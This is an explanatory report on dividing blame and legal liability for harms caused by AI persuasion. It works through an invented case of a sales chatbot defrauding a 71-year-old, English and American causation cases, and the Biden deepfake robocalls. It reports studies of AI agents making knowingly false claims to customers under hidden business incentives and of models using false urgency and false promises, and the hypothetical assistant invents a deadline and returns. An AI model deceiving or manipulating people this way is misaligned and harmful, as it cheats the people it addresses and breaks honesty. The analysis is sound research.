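# Allocating responsibility for harms caused by AI persuasion

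## Who takes part when an AI persuades someone into harm, and what is being divided?

AI persuasion is a process in which an AI system changes what its users believe. Burtell and Woodside (2023) define it roughly this way in *Artificial Influence*, and they deliberately leave out intention. Human persuaders normally mean to persuade, but a chatbot can change someone's mind even if nobody, including its designers, wanted it to. Sometimes a person acts on the new belief and is harmed, for example by losing their savings or stopping a medicine. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that an AI system is not a legal person under American tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Nobody can sue it and it cannot compensate anyone, so courts have to trace its part in the harm to a person or a company.

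### The four parties

Up to four parties could be responsible. The *developer* trained the underlying model. The *deployer* offers the AI system to the public or runs it for its own purposes. The *commissioning user* directs the system to persuade someone else. The *persuaded person* changes their beliefs or decisions as a result, and may suffer the harm.

Developer and deployer are roles, and one company can hold both. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. But when Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4, OpenAI was the developer and Microsoft the deployer. Legislators have started to use these terms too. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a 2026 Colorado statute on automated decision-making applies to any entity doing business in the state that is a "developer" or "deployer" of the technology it covers. The statute covers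 decisions about people, not persuasion, but the same division of roles applies to persuasion.

AI persuasion is *commissioned* when a user asks the system to influence someone else, for instance by writing to a sales prospect, and *uncommissioned* when nobody asked for the influence. Uncommissioned persuasion usually affects the system's own user. Burtell and Woodside's example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was assigned in 2022 to check the company's language model LaMDA for discriminatory language and became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had not wanted. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) cites press reports of a much worse case, in which a Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. Because no user commissioned the persuasion,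 such cases can look like a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which it seems someone should answer although nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

The line between the two is not always clear. A shop that instructs its own chatbot to push certain products is a deployer, but it has also asked for the persuasion, so it seems right to judge it partly as a commissioning user. And a user who commissions persuasion can also get something they didn't ask for.

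### Dana, Ruth, Pitchline and Modelco

The rest of this report uses an invented case based on that last possibility. Dana, who promotes an investment scheme, told an AI sales assistant to persuade Ruth, who is 71, to invest $100,000. The assistant is a chatbot that a company called Pitchline runs on a model built by another company, Modelco. It told Ruth that the offer was about to close and quoted returns the scheme had never earned. It made up both the deadline and the returns, and Dana had asked for neither. Modelco's tests had shown that the model tends to do this when it is trying to make a sale. Pitchline had switched off a warning in the chat window that told customers to check deadlines and figures before paying. Ruth's bank advised her against the investment, but she went ahead and lost everything.

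| Party | What they did | What they knew | What could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, commissioning user | Chose Ruth and set the goal | That the assistant was pressing Ruth to invest, but not that it would make things up | Checking its messages, or making the pitch herself |
| Pitchline, deployer | Ran the assistant and switched off the warning | What the warning was for | Leaving it on, or blocking claims about returns that nobody had checked |
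| Modelco, developer | Built the model and released it | Its own test results | Training the tendency out, or refusing to supply the model for sales |
| Ruth, persuaded person | Paid $100,000 | Her bank's advice, but not that the claims were false | Following the advice, or checking the claims |

The example leaves open whether Dana believed in the scheme, whether she read the conversation before Ruth paid, and whether Modelco told Pitchline about its tests, because each of these facts affects how responsibility is divided.

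Models do make false claims like the invented deadline. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents with simulated customers. In the scored cases, the customer had a documented right to something, such as a refund to their card. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to. They scored only the cases it answered correctly, so that ignorance could not explain a later false denial. They then gave the agent a private business reason to prefer the other outcome, without mentioning lying. Averaged over all 18 models, the agents made false claims in about 24 to 25 percent of scored cases. An explicit instruction to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation raised that to around 69 percent.

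The differences between models matter more for Modelco than the average. GPT-5.5 made no false claims under the incentive alone and Claude Opus 4.8 made almost none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half of the cases. Developers can evidently measure this tendency before release, and some developers' models hardly show it, so Modelco would struggle to present the false returns as a freak event.

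Something similar happens in sales copy. In one example from *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a baseline model wrote a pitch for a phone case that didn't mention its material. A version trained on audience feedback wrote that the case was silicone, though nothing in the product details supported this.

### Giving reasons and manipulating

Not all persuasion wrongs the person persuaded. El-Sayed and colleagues separate *rational persuasion*, which gives someone relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from *manipulation*, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. The assistant's invented deadline and returns both match manipulative cues that Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used in a large set of experiments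 at Google DeepMind, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The deadline is "false urgency", which pressures someone to decide by stressing a short time limit. The returns are a "false promise", an offered reward that is very unlikely to materialise.

Many philosophers define manipulation as deliberately and covertly exploiting someone's weakness. By that definition, it is hard to say that anyone manipulated Ruth with the deadline, since no human thought of it. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative *outputs* by what a message is likely to do to the reader's reasoning. Their definition seems more useful here because it lets us call the messages to Ruth manipulative before looking for the people answerable for them.

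Akbulut and colleagues measured how often this happens without a request. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the covert goal of moving people to one side of a public policy question, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. An automated judge still found at least one manipulative cue in 8.8 percent of its replies, compared with 30.3 percent when the instructions asked for such cues. Most of the cues it found appealed to fear or guilt or maligned other groups, so the figure is weak evidence about fake deadlines in particular. But the set-up is close to Dana's, because the model was given a goal and not asked to cheat.

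Both teams also distinguish *process harm*, the wrong done to someone's capacity to decide for themselves, from *outcome harm*, the bad result. Either can occur alone. If Ruth had ignored the assistant, its messages would still have been an attempt to cheat her. Honest persuasion can also cause harm, as when someone persuades a carer to give a child a nutritious meal and neither of them knows about the child's allergy. If the assistant had told Ruth the truth, including the risks, and the scheme had failed anyway, she would have lost the same $100,000 but had much less reason to complain. In practice, honest and manipulative persuasion are mixed. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

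### Cause, blame and liability

In a case like Ruth's, "responsible" can mean at least three things. *Causal responsibility* means only that a party's actions contributed to the outcome. *Moral blame* is a judgement of a person's conduct, based on what they did, what they knew or should have known, and how much control they had. *Legal liability* is a duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment.

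Someone can cause a harm, deserve blame for it or owe damages for it without doing all three. The bank that carried out Ruth's transfer was a cause of her loss, but few people would blame it, because it had warned her. An employer can owe damages for an employee's careless driving even if the employer did nothing wrong. A nephew who talks Ruth into a bad investment out of spite, using only true statements, deserves blame but may well owe her nothing.

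Negligence is the most common link between blame and liability. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a negligence claim in American law generally requires a duty of care, a breach of it, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damage. In their experiment, they put three of these to mock jurors in plain terms, asking whether the party failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened but for what the party did, and whether the party could have foreseen it. Pitchline looks weak on care and foresight. It seems to have a stronger argument on the "but for" test, because Ruth had already disregarded a warning from her bank.

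How much blame someone deserves depends on their own conduct, so blaming Modelco does not by itself reduce Dana's blame. Suppose two lifeguards are both looking at their phones while a swimmer drowns, and either could have saved him. Neither is half as much to blame because the other was there. Other people's behaviour can matter indirectly. If Modelco had hidden its test results, for example, Pitchline would deserve less blame because it would have known less. Dana, Pitchline and Modelco might therefore each be seriously to blame for what happened to Ruth, and if their blame were expressed as percentages, the three figures would not need to add up to 100.

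Compensation does have to add up to a fixed total. Ruth lost $100,000, and compensatory damages are meant to repay that loss once. The amounts the others pay and any part of the loss she bears herself must total $100,000, so if one party's share is smaller, someone else's is larger. Fines and prison terms don't count toward this total because they don't repay her. When a jury finds a defendant "40 percent at fault", courts use that number to calculate payments, under rules that differ from state to state. It would be a poor guide to how badly the defendant behaved.

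### How far a conversation with an AI moves people

All of this assumes that talking to an AI can change what people decide. Controlled experiments show that it can, though the size of the effect varies greatly with the setting.

The experiment nearest to Ruth's situation is the finance part of Akbulut and colleagues' work, with 3,309 participants in the United States, Britain and India. People divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, then either chatted with a model that argued for one of the funds or read static cards slanted the same way, and then divided the money again. Among those who had first preferred the other fund, 65 percent switched after talking to a model instructed to use manipulative cues, against 35 percent after reading the cards (an odds ratio of 3.44). But 62 percent switched when the model was given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive,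 and the difference between the two chat groups was not statistically significant. This makes it harder to argue that the lies caused the switching. Results also do not transfer from one field to another. When the choice was between two health supplements, the model without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4 percent picked one. With a chatbot instructed to push them, 61.2 percent did, and fewer than one in four of those people noticed any steering. Telling participants in advance and labelling the titles "Sponsored" lowered the figure only to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. This result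 is a reason to doubt that Pitchline's warning to check the facts would have saved Ruth, although that warning differs from a label that reveals a commercial motive.

Persuasion has a much smaller effect when the chatbot has to wait for the topic to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued the point moved a comparison group by 0.36, about ten times as much. One reason is that 40 percent of the stealth group never had a conversation in which basic income came up.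 Ruth's assistant was openly selling to her, so her case is closer to the single conversation.

Unrequested flattery also doesn't always push people in the expected direction. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants were given a selection of 30 decision tasks and said which way they were leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for the person's own leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they used the chatbot than if they didn't. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted the reverse. A plaintiff who blames a sycophantic chatbot for an extreme decision may be right about their own case, but cannot rely on the average effect to support the claim.

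AI persuasion can also affect opinions and actions differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a persuasive AI conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points, and that effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour. Ruth's loss came from a payment, so studies that measure only opinions are weak evidence about it.

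Even a large average effect on behaviour does not show what caused one person's decision. In the book experiment, 61.2 percent of participants chose a sponsored title after the chatbot's pitch. If 22.4 percent would have chosen one with the search page anyway, then the chatbot caused the choice for at least 38.8 percent of participants, or 63 percent of those who chose a sponsored title. The rest may have chosen one regardless, and the data don't identify who they were. For the investment task, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 44 percent with the model that had a goal but no manipulative instructions. Civil courts usually ask whether a cause is more likely than not, so the book figure would meet that standard and the investment figure, taken alone, would not. Both figures describe groups of other people, so in Ruth's case a court would want the chat log, her earlier plans for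 the money and what she told the bank.

It would also have to decide what to compare Ruth's decision with, and the comparison differs for each party. For Dana, it is a case in which no assistant contacted Ruth. For Modelco, it is the same sales pitch without the invented deadline and returns. For Pitchline, it is the same false pitch with the warning on the screen. Ruth might well have kept her money in the first case and lost it in the other two.

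## Does the persuaded person's own choice relieve everyone else?

Dana, Pitchline and Modelco can all argue in their defence that nobody took Ruth's money from her. She listened to the pitch, heard her bank's advice and paid. Even if she would have kept her $100,000 had the assistant never contacted her, they can argue that her decision caused the loss and relieves them of responsibility for what they did earlier. Lawyers call a later event that relieves an earlier party of responsibility an *intervening act*.

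### Hart and Honoré on choices and reasons

Any harm has countless necessary conditions, but people call only a few of them causes. The classic account of why is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate their answer with a forest fire. If someone starts a small fire and a breeze spreads it, we treat the breeze as part of the background and say that the person burned down the forest. If the fire spreads only because a stranger pours petrol on it, we say that the stranger did it. Hart and Honoré wrote that a "free, deliberate, and informed" act by a second person normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, unless the two are acting together.

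Honoré gave one reason not to trace results back through people's choices without limit in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* (2001). If we did, a student who passed an exam would have to share the achievement with every parent, teacher and doctor who had made it possible. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, concludes from experimental psychology that the emphasis on choice is well founded. Critics answer that a good way of explaining events may still be unsuitable for deciding who should pay for them.

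The forest example doesn't fit persuasion very well, because the stranger with the petrol acted for his own reasons, whereas a persuader supplies the reason. Hart and Honoré treated supplying a reason as a separate kind of responsibility. In Honoré's later account, people can be answerable for advising or encouraging someone to do harm, or for coercing or deceiving them into it, but we naturally say that one person *caused* another to act only in cases of coercion and deceit. He adds that advice can contribute to a decision even when nobody can show that the person would have decided differently without it, because people often act on several reasons at once. In his essay "Causation in the Law", which shares its title with Hart and Honoré's book, John Gardner makes the related point that courts seem to make people bear more of the risk of what they give others a *reason* to do than of what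 they merely give others an *opportunity* to do.

So "Ruth chose to pay" would be a good defence for her bank, which only made the payment possible, but it is a weaker one for Dana, who set out to get Ruth to make that choice.

### A free adult choice: *R v Kennedy (No 2)*

English criminal courts are reluctant to call a persuader a cause. In 1996 Simon Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed the conviction. Lord Bingham explained that criminal law generally treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves, so someone who influences their decision does not cause it. He quoted the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging someone to do something may make them much more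 likely to do it, but does not cause them to do it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil. The Lords held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug.

Prosecutors can often charge an instigator under the doctrine of *complicity*, which makes people answerable for helping or encouraging someone else's crime. It did not apply here because Bosque had committed no crime. *Causing trouble* (2007), a note on the case from a New Zealand criminal-law blog, points out that many countries make using the drug an offence, and that helping someone commit that offence could support a manslaughter charge. Ruth committed no crime by investing either, so nobody can be her accomplice.

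The philosopher Michael Moore objects to the rule that a person's deliberate choice breaks the chain of causation, because a person's reasons are among the causes of what they do. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, agrees that choices have causes but defends the rule on moral grounds. A conviction labels someone a criminal, and he argues that another person's deliberate choice should not be able to bring that about.

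The argument has much less force in civil law, where the question is usually who bears a loss. Simester cites as a contrast *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), in which a decorator left a customer's house unlocked for two hours and had to pay for what a thief stole, although the thief chose as freely as Bosque did. American courts have not always gone that far. In 1910 a Kentucky court held that a railway that had spilled petrol through a town would not be liable for the fire if a bystander had lit it on purpose.

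### Deception and the word "informed"

Lord Bingham allowed exceptions, including for the young, the vulnerable, and people acting under duress, deception or mistake. A choice made under deception or mistake is not "informed", but a recent English murder case shows that a lie in the background is not enough.

Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old retired teacher, and stood to inherit from him. Field wanted Farquhar to die and gave him whisky. Farquhar, who had also taken a sedative, drank it and died. A jury convicted Field of murder in 2019, and the Court of Appeal at first upheld the verdict. The judges compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who goes into the sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

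In April 2026 a different panel of the Court of Appeal disagreed, in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026). It reasoned that the swimmer goes in because of the promise, which is false and so makes the swim more dangerous than he thinks, whereas Farquhar knew that he was drinking whisky, and there was no evidence that he drank it because he expected Field to look after him. The judges added that secretly giving him the sedative would have been different, since the whisky would then have been more dangerous than he knew. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal. According to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, it held that the trial judge had misdirected the jury on whether Farquhar's own decision broke the chain of causation. Field now faces a retrial.

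The Court of Appeal reasoned that a lie hiding how risky an act is can make the decision uninformed, but a secret wish for it to end badly does not. The assistant lied to Ruth about the investment itself by inventing returns, so she is in the swimmer's position. Her case would be closer to Farquhar if the assistant had told her only the truth and Dana had merely kept quiet about her own commission.

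Ruth would still have to show that the false returns influenced her, but they need not have been her only reason. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), an investor lent money to a company partly because its directors had lied about what the money was for and partly because he had misunderstood what security he would get. The English Court of Appeal still held the directors liable.

### Pressure and the word "free"

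Pressure can make a choice unfree even when the person knows exactly what they are doing. Simester gives the example of a threat so frightening that fear dominates the person's other motives. The court in *Commonwealth v. Carter* went further, treating a choice as unfree even though there was no threat.

Michelle Carter was 17 and her boyfriend Conrad Roy was 18 when he died by suicide in 2014. Roy had depression and had attempted suicide before. Carter first urged him to get help, but later pressed him in many text messages to kill himself. On the day he died, he broke off the attempt, and Carter later told a friend that she had ordered him over the phone to go back. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld her conviction for involuntary manslaughter. Roy was not misinformed about anything important. The court reasoned that Carter had recklessly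 pressured a vulnerable person until she overpowered his will to live. Toohey (2019) notes that the judges relied on her "badgering" him when she knew he was ill and in a weakened state.

*Carter* and *Kennedy* are easier to reconcile than they look, since Kennedy had put no pressure on Bosque. It is harder to say how much pressure is enough to make the persuader responsible. Roy's illness, Carter's knowledge of it, her long campaign of messages and her order on the phone all supported her conviction, so we can infer little from the case about how a court would rule if one of them were missing.

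The invented deadline was much milder pressure than that. A real deadline would have hurried Ruth just as much, and few people would say that it took away her freedom. This one was wrong because it was false, so, like the invented returns, it is a reason to call her decision uninformed. It may also have left her less time to check the returns.

### Children, illness and dependence

Young people may fail one condition or the other. A small child may not understand a risk, while a teenager may understand it fully but be less able than an adult to resist repeated pressure. But an adult who persuades a child is not automatically responsible for whatever the child does next. Simester cites an 1827 case in which a man offered his child a sip of an alcoholic drink, and the child unexpectedly seized it, drank it all and died. The court found that the man had not caused the death. Courts also ask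 whether the response was too extraordinary to attribute to the person who prompted it.

Mental illness can also impair a person's understanding of the facts or their control over their actions. Someone with a delusion is misinformed about the world, while someone in a manic episode may know the facts but have lost much of their control over what they do. A diagnosis alone doesn't establish either impairment. Many people with depression make free and informed decisions about their money, and treating them all as incapable would insult them and stop them from making decisions that are theirs to make.

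Dependence is the least settled of these conditions. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the Cambridge Law Journal, objects that Bosque was addicted to the drug, and that an addict taking his next dose is a strange model of free choice. This is a fair criticism of the result, but the prosecution in *Kennedy* had not argued that any exception applied, so the Lords did not have to decide whether addiction was one. In *Field*, the Court of Appeal mentioned that Farquhar was not an alcoholic and so had no addiction that might have impaired his ability to choose freely, which suggests that addiction could matter in another case. Emotional dependence is even less settled. The same judges cited recent prosecutions over suicides that followed prolonged domestic abuse as a reason for the Supreme Court to consider the subject.

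*Novus Actus and Beyond* would replace the yes-or-no test with a scale, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg. If it took an extraordinary push to make someone act, the act belongs partly to whoever pushed them. If a slight nudge was enough, the act is mainly their own, unless the other person knew about a weakness and deliberately exploited it. This seems a better guide to blame than the original rule, because people can be more or less free and informed, but it is a worse guide for a criminal court, because defendants must be able to know in advance what is forbidden.

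### Why true reasons are the hardest case

Suppose instead that the assistant had told Ruth only the truth, including the risks, and argued so well that she invested. None of the exceptions applies, because she is an adult, nobody threatened her, and she knew what she was buying.

A persuader is not responsible for a harm just because the persuaded person's choice was predictable. Predictability does matter on Feinberg's view, since the more predictable a reaction is, the less it relieves the person who provoked it of responsibility, and a company can now measure how predictable its customers are. If it knows that its chatbot will get 61 percent of shoppers to pick a sponsored book, as in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, it cannot call any of those sales a surprise. But a doctor can also predict that most of her patients will accept a treatment once she has explained it. She influences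 their decisions by making them better informed, so anyone who blames her if the treatment fails has to say what she should have done differently.

An honest persuader may well have caused the harm, but it is hard to say what they did wrong, and I think this is the main obstacle to blaming them. When truthful persuasion does seem blameworthy, there is usually some other fault. The spiteful nephew from the previous section meant to harm Ruth. A financial adviser who recommends a suitable-sounding product for the commission breaks a duty to put the client first. A salesman who mentions only the good years tells no lies but leaves his customer poorly informed.

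### Encouraging and assisting: *State v. Melchert-Dinkel*

American free-speech law also limits liability, for reasons unrelated to causation. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse in Minnesota, answered people who had posted on suicide websites, encouraged them to kill themselves and falsely told them that he would die too. Two of them died by suicide. A state statute made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist someone in taking their own life, and a trial court convicted him of advising and encouraging.

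In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed Melchert-Dinkel's convictions, holding that the state may punish people for assisting a suicide but not for advising or encouraging one. The reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *Helping Someone Kill Himself Is Illegal* (2014), is that a ban on encouragement would make general discussions of suicide a crime. Assisting is narrower because it means giving a particular person what they need, although words alone can do that. The court sent the case back for a finding on whether Melchert-Dinkel had assisted anyone. One dissent argued that he could not be punished even for assisting, since he had only communicated. By contrast, Dorf on Law's *Suicide, Speech, and the Constitution* (2014) argues that the majority was wrong to strike down the ban on encouragement.

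The ruling leaves open whether the two people chose freely. Under Hart and Honoré's test, Melchert-Dinkel might have fared worse, because his promise to die with them resembles the false friend's promise to the swimmer. Carter also argued that the state was punishing her for speech. She lost because the Massachusetts court saw her offence as reckless pressure on one vulnerable person, not as "words alone". Neither case would help much if a defendant had lied to get money, because American courts have long punished such lies as fraud.

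### Suicide as an intervening act in tort

Civil courts used to treat suicide as a standard example of an intervening act. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision became mentally ill and died by suicide eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act was the legal cause of his death, and his family recovered nothing for it.

Courts have since made exceptions. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a defendant who negligently makes someone mentally ill is liable for that person's self-harm if the illness keeps them from realising what they are doing or leaves them unable to resist the impulse. These alternatives correspond closely to "informed" and "free". A California court added an exception for deliberate cruelty in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A defendant who intends to cause serious mental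 distress can be liable for a suicide if the distress is a substantial factor in it, even if the person was not mentally ill.

Another exception covers hospitals, jails and others with a duty to prevent the suicide. In the English case *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner of sound mind died by suicide after officers failed to take proper precautions. The House of Lords held the police liable because they had a duty to guard against that choice, but it halved the damages because he was partly responsible for his death. This exception could matter a great deal for AI companies, including in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, because it applies even when the choice was free and informed. It could also help Ruth. If Pitchline had a duty to protect customers from paying based on unchecked figures, it could hardly use her decision to do so as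 a defence.

### What Ruth's carelessness changes

Ruth could have checked the returns, and her bank had given her a reason to. This does little to reduce anyone else's blame, because blame, unlike compensation, has no fixed total. Gardner argues that the same is true of causal responsibility. If one man pays another to commit a murder, the killer contributes no less to the death than he would have unpaid. And if Dana picked Ruth because she seemed unlikely to check, Ruth's trust makes Dana's conduct worse.

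A persuader can be less to blame if they had good reason to expect the other person to take care. A seller who sincerely advises a buyer to show the figures to an accountant has done something to prevent a bad decision. Pitchline could have made a similar claim while its warning was on the screen.

A victim's carelessness can reduce compensation for negligence, or in a few American states rule it out, but in fraud cases many courts do not let the deceiver argue that the victim was too trusting. In *Chamberlin v. Fuller* (1887), a Vermont court refused to let a swindler keep his gains just because his victim "is by chance a fool". In *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002), the House of Lords likewise declined to reduce a deceived bank's damages for the bank's own fault. If carelessness were a defence to fraud, swindlers would do best by choosing the most gullible victims.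 However, someone who knows that a statement is false, or to whom it is obviously false, cannot claim to have relied on it.

### Whether Ruth's choice is a defence

Ruth paid deliberately and, as far as we know, freely. But she did not know that the returns were invented, so her choice was not informed and should not relieve the others of responsibility for the lie. Her bank's advice does not change this unless it exposed the lie. A warning that the investment was bad would have left her believing in the returns. If the bank had told her that the returns never happened and she had paid anyway, her choice would have looked much more like Bosque's.

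The assistant is not a person in law, so its invention of false claims cannot count as a second person's free choice intervening between Dana's instruction and Ruth's decision. Gardner notes that someone who kills with a mechanism is directly responsible even if the mechanism leaves something to chance. Dana would have to argue instead that the false claims were too extraordinary to attribute to her. That would be difficult, because models in the customer-service experiment made false claims in about a quarter of the scored cases without anyone telling them to lie.

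Dana, Pitchline and Modelco are each liable only if they also did something wrong, and the kind of wrong affects how much Ruth's carelessness will reduce what she can recover. Fraud generally requires a person who knows that a statement is false or does not care whether it is true. If Dana read the conversation before Ruth paid, recognised the returns as false and let the sale go ahead, Ruth has a good argument that Dana cannot blame her for being credulous. If Dana never looked, Ruth may be left with a negligence claim, in which her failure to check counts against her. The question is harder for Modelco, and for Pitchline if it had seen the test results, because a company that knows its model tends to invent figures and still lets it sell investments could be seen as either careless about the truth or indifferent to it.

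## How far does the person who commissioned the persuasion answer for it?

Dana left the whole pitch to the assistant, which invented the returns without being asked. Even if Ruth's decision doesn't excuse the people behind that lie, Dana can object that she neither told it nor wanted it. Criminal law has long dealt with people who get others to act for them, and its usual rule counts against Dana, but only up to a point.

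### Innocent agents

In *R v Michael* (1840), an English mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left it on a mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although she hadn't given the baby the laudanum herself.

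Lawyers call the nurse and her son *innocent agents*. An innocent agent carries out the act of a crime but cannot be guilty of it, usually because of age, illness or ignorance of the facts. The law treats whoever caused them to act as the one who committed the act. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, contains a similar rule.

An AI system cannot be guilty of anything, so it seems to fit the description even better than the nurse. If Dana had hired a human salesman who knowingly lied to Ruth, he would have been the main offender and Dana at most his accomplice. With software in his place, Dana becomes the main offender.

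But the doctrine attributes only the act to the person behind it, who must still have the state of mind that the offence requires. The mother in *Michael* had it because she meant the baby to die, so it was no defence that the poison reached the baby by a route she hadn't planned. Dana, by contrast, meant Ruth to invest, which is a lawful aim. The sale was wrong because of the method, which the assistant chose.

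Civil courts have faced a version of this problem with human agents. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew that it had serious defects. His estate agent did not, and gave the buyers a falsely favourable account of it. The English Court of Appeal found no fraud, because the agent was not dishonest and the owner had not told him to say it. A court could not combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's words to establish fraud. The result could have been different if the owner had deliberately kept his agent ignorant so that he would unknowingly mislead the buyers. Dana's position is stronger than the owner's if she had no idea that the returns were false, and much weaker if she gave the assistant a vague goal because she didn't want to hear about its methods.

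Dana's responsibility is also limited when the harm is unforeseen. If the false deadline had sent Ruth hurrying to her bank and she had fallen on the steps, Dana could fairly say that this was not the kind of harm that makes a sales pitch dangerous. She can't say that about the $100,000, because losing the money is the obvious risk of any investment pitch.

### The Biden robocalls

Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, left almost no decisions to the AI system he used. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, 9,581 phone calls imitating President Biden's voice went out to likely Democratic voters. The calls told them to "save" their vote for November, implying that they couldn't vote then if they voted in the primary.

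The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, reconstructed the operation from emails, texts and an interview with Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he wrote the script himself and included the word "malarkey" because people associate it with Biden. He supplied the list of voters and chose the time of the calls. He also had the calls display the phone number of a prominent New Hampshire Democrat who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. That Democrat then spent two days dealing with confused voters.

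Several others made the calls possible. Paul Carpenter, a street magician in New Orleans, made the audio for $150. *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (Ramer, 2024) reports that he told the Associated Press he had thought Kramer worked for Biden. In another version of the story, carried by CJME, he recalled Kramer saying the job would save the candidate a trip to the recording studio. "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it," he said. If his account is true, this comparison overstates his blame, because a gunsmith knows he is making a gun. Kramer supported Carpenter's account, saying Carpenter had not known how he would use the recording. When the story broke, Kramer sent Carpenter a link to it with a one-word message telling him to keep quiet.

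Carpenter used software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. According to *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024), the company allowed clones of politicians only for humour or mockery that listeners would recognise as parody. A person familiar with the matter told the reporters that ElevenLabs had traced the recording and suspended the user's account. The company's detection tool at first gave the telephone recording a 2 percent chance of being synthetic or made with ElevenLabs software, and found an 84 percent match only after outside researchers had cleaned up the sound.

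Voice Broadcasting placed the calls for Kramer using the equipment of an affiliate, Life Corporation. Lingo Telecom then put 3,978 of them onto the telephone network with the highest of three trust ratings for caller identification. The FCC's *Order* (2024) on Lingo explains that Lingo relied on Life Corporation's certification that it checked its customers' numbers, and on its 16 years as a customer, and took no further step to find out whether the caller had any right to the number.

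An FCC commissioner argued that these contributions worked together. The calls might have had less impact if Kramer had not been able to copy the voice so easily, and Lingo could have limited the damage by checking. Whether or not such help amounts to complicity, it did not reduce Kramer's own responsibility.

### What the regulator, the jury and the civil court decided

Lingo agreed on 21 August 2024 to pay a $1 million penalty, half of what the FCC had proposed, for vouching for the caller's number. On 26 September the commission fined Kramer $6 million. It counted $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled the total because his conduct was serious.

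The law the commission applied forbids anyone to *cause* a false caller number to appear with intent to defraud or do harm. The commission therefore didn't need to show that Kramer had made the calls himself, or that any voter had believed the message. His detailed instructions to Voice Broadcasting were enough to show that he caused the false number to appear, and much the same details proved his intent.

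In the criminal case, however, a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges on 13 June 2025. He had faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. County attorneys across New Hampshire had brought the charges, which were combined in one trial, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

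Kramer's acquittal is hardly evidence that commissioners can avoid responsibility because of the systems they use. He admitted in court that he had orchestrated the calls, and testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers' arguments were about election law, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges* (Ramer, 2025). They said the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, so the voter suppression statute did not apply. They also said that the message never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate. None of these arguments depended on a machine having made the voice or on other people having placed the calls.

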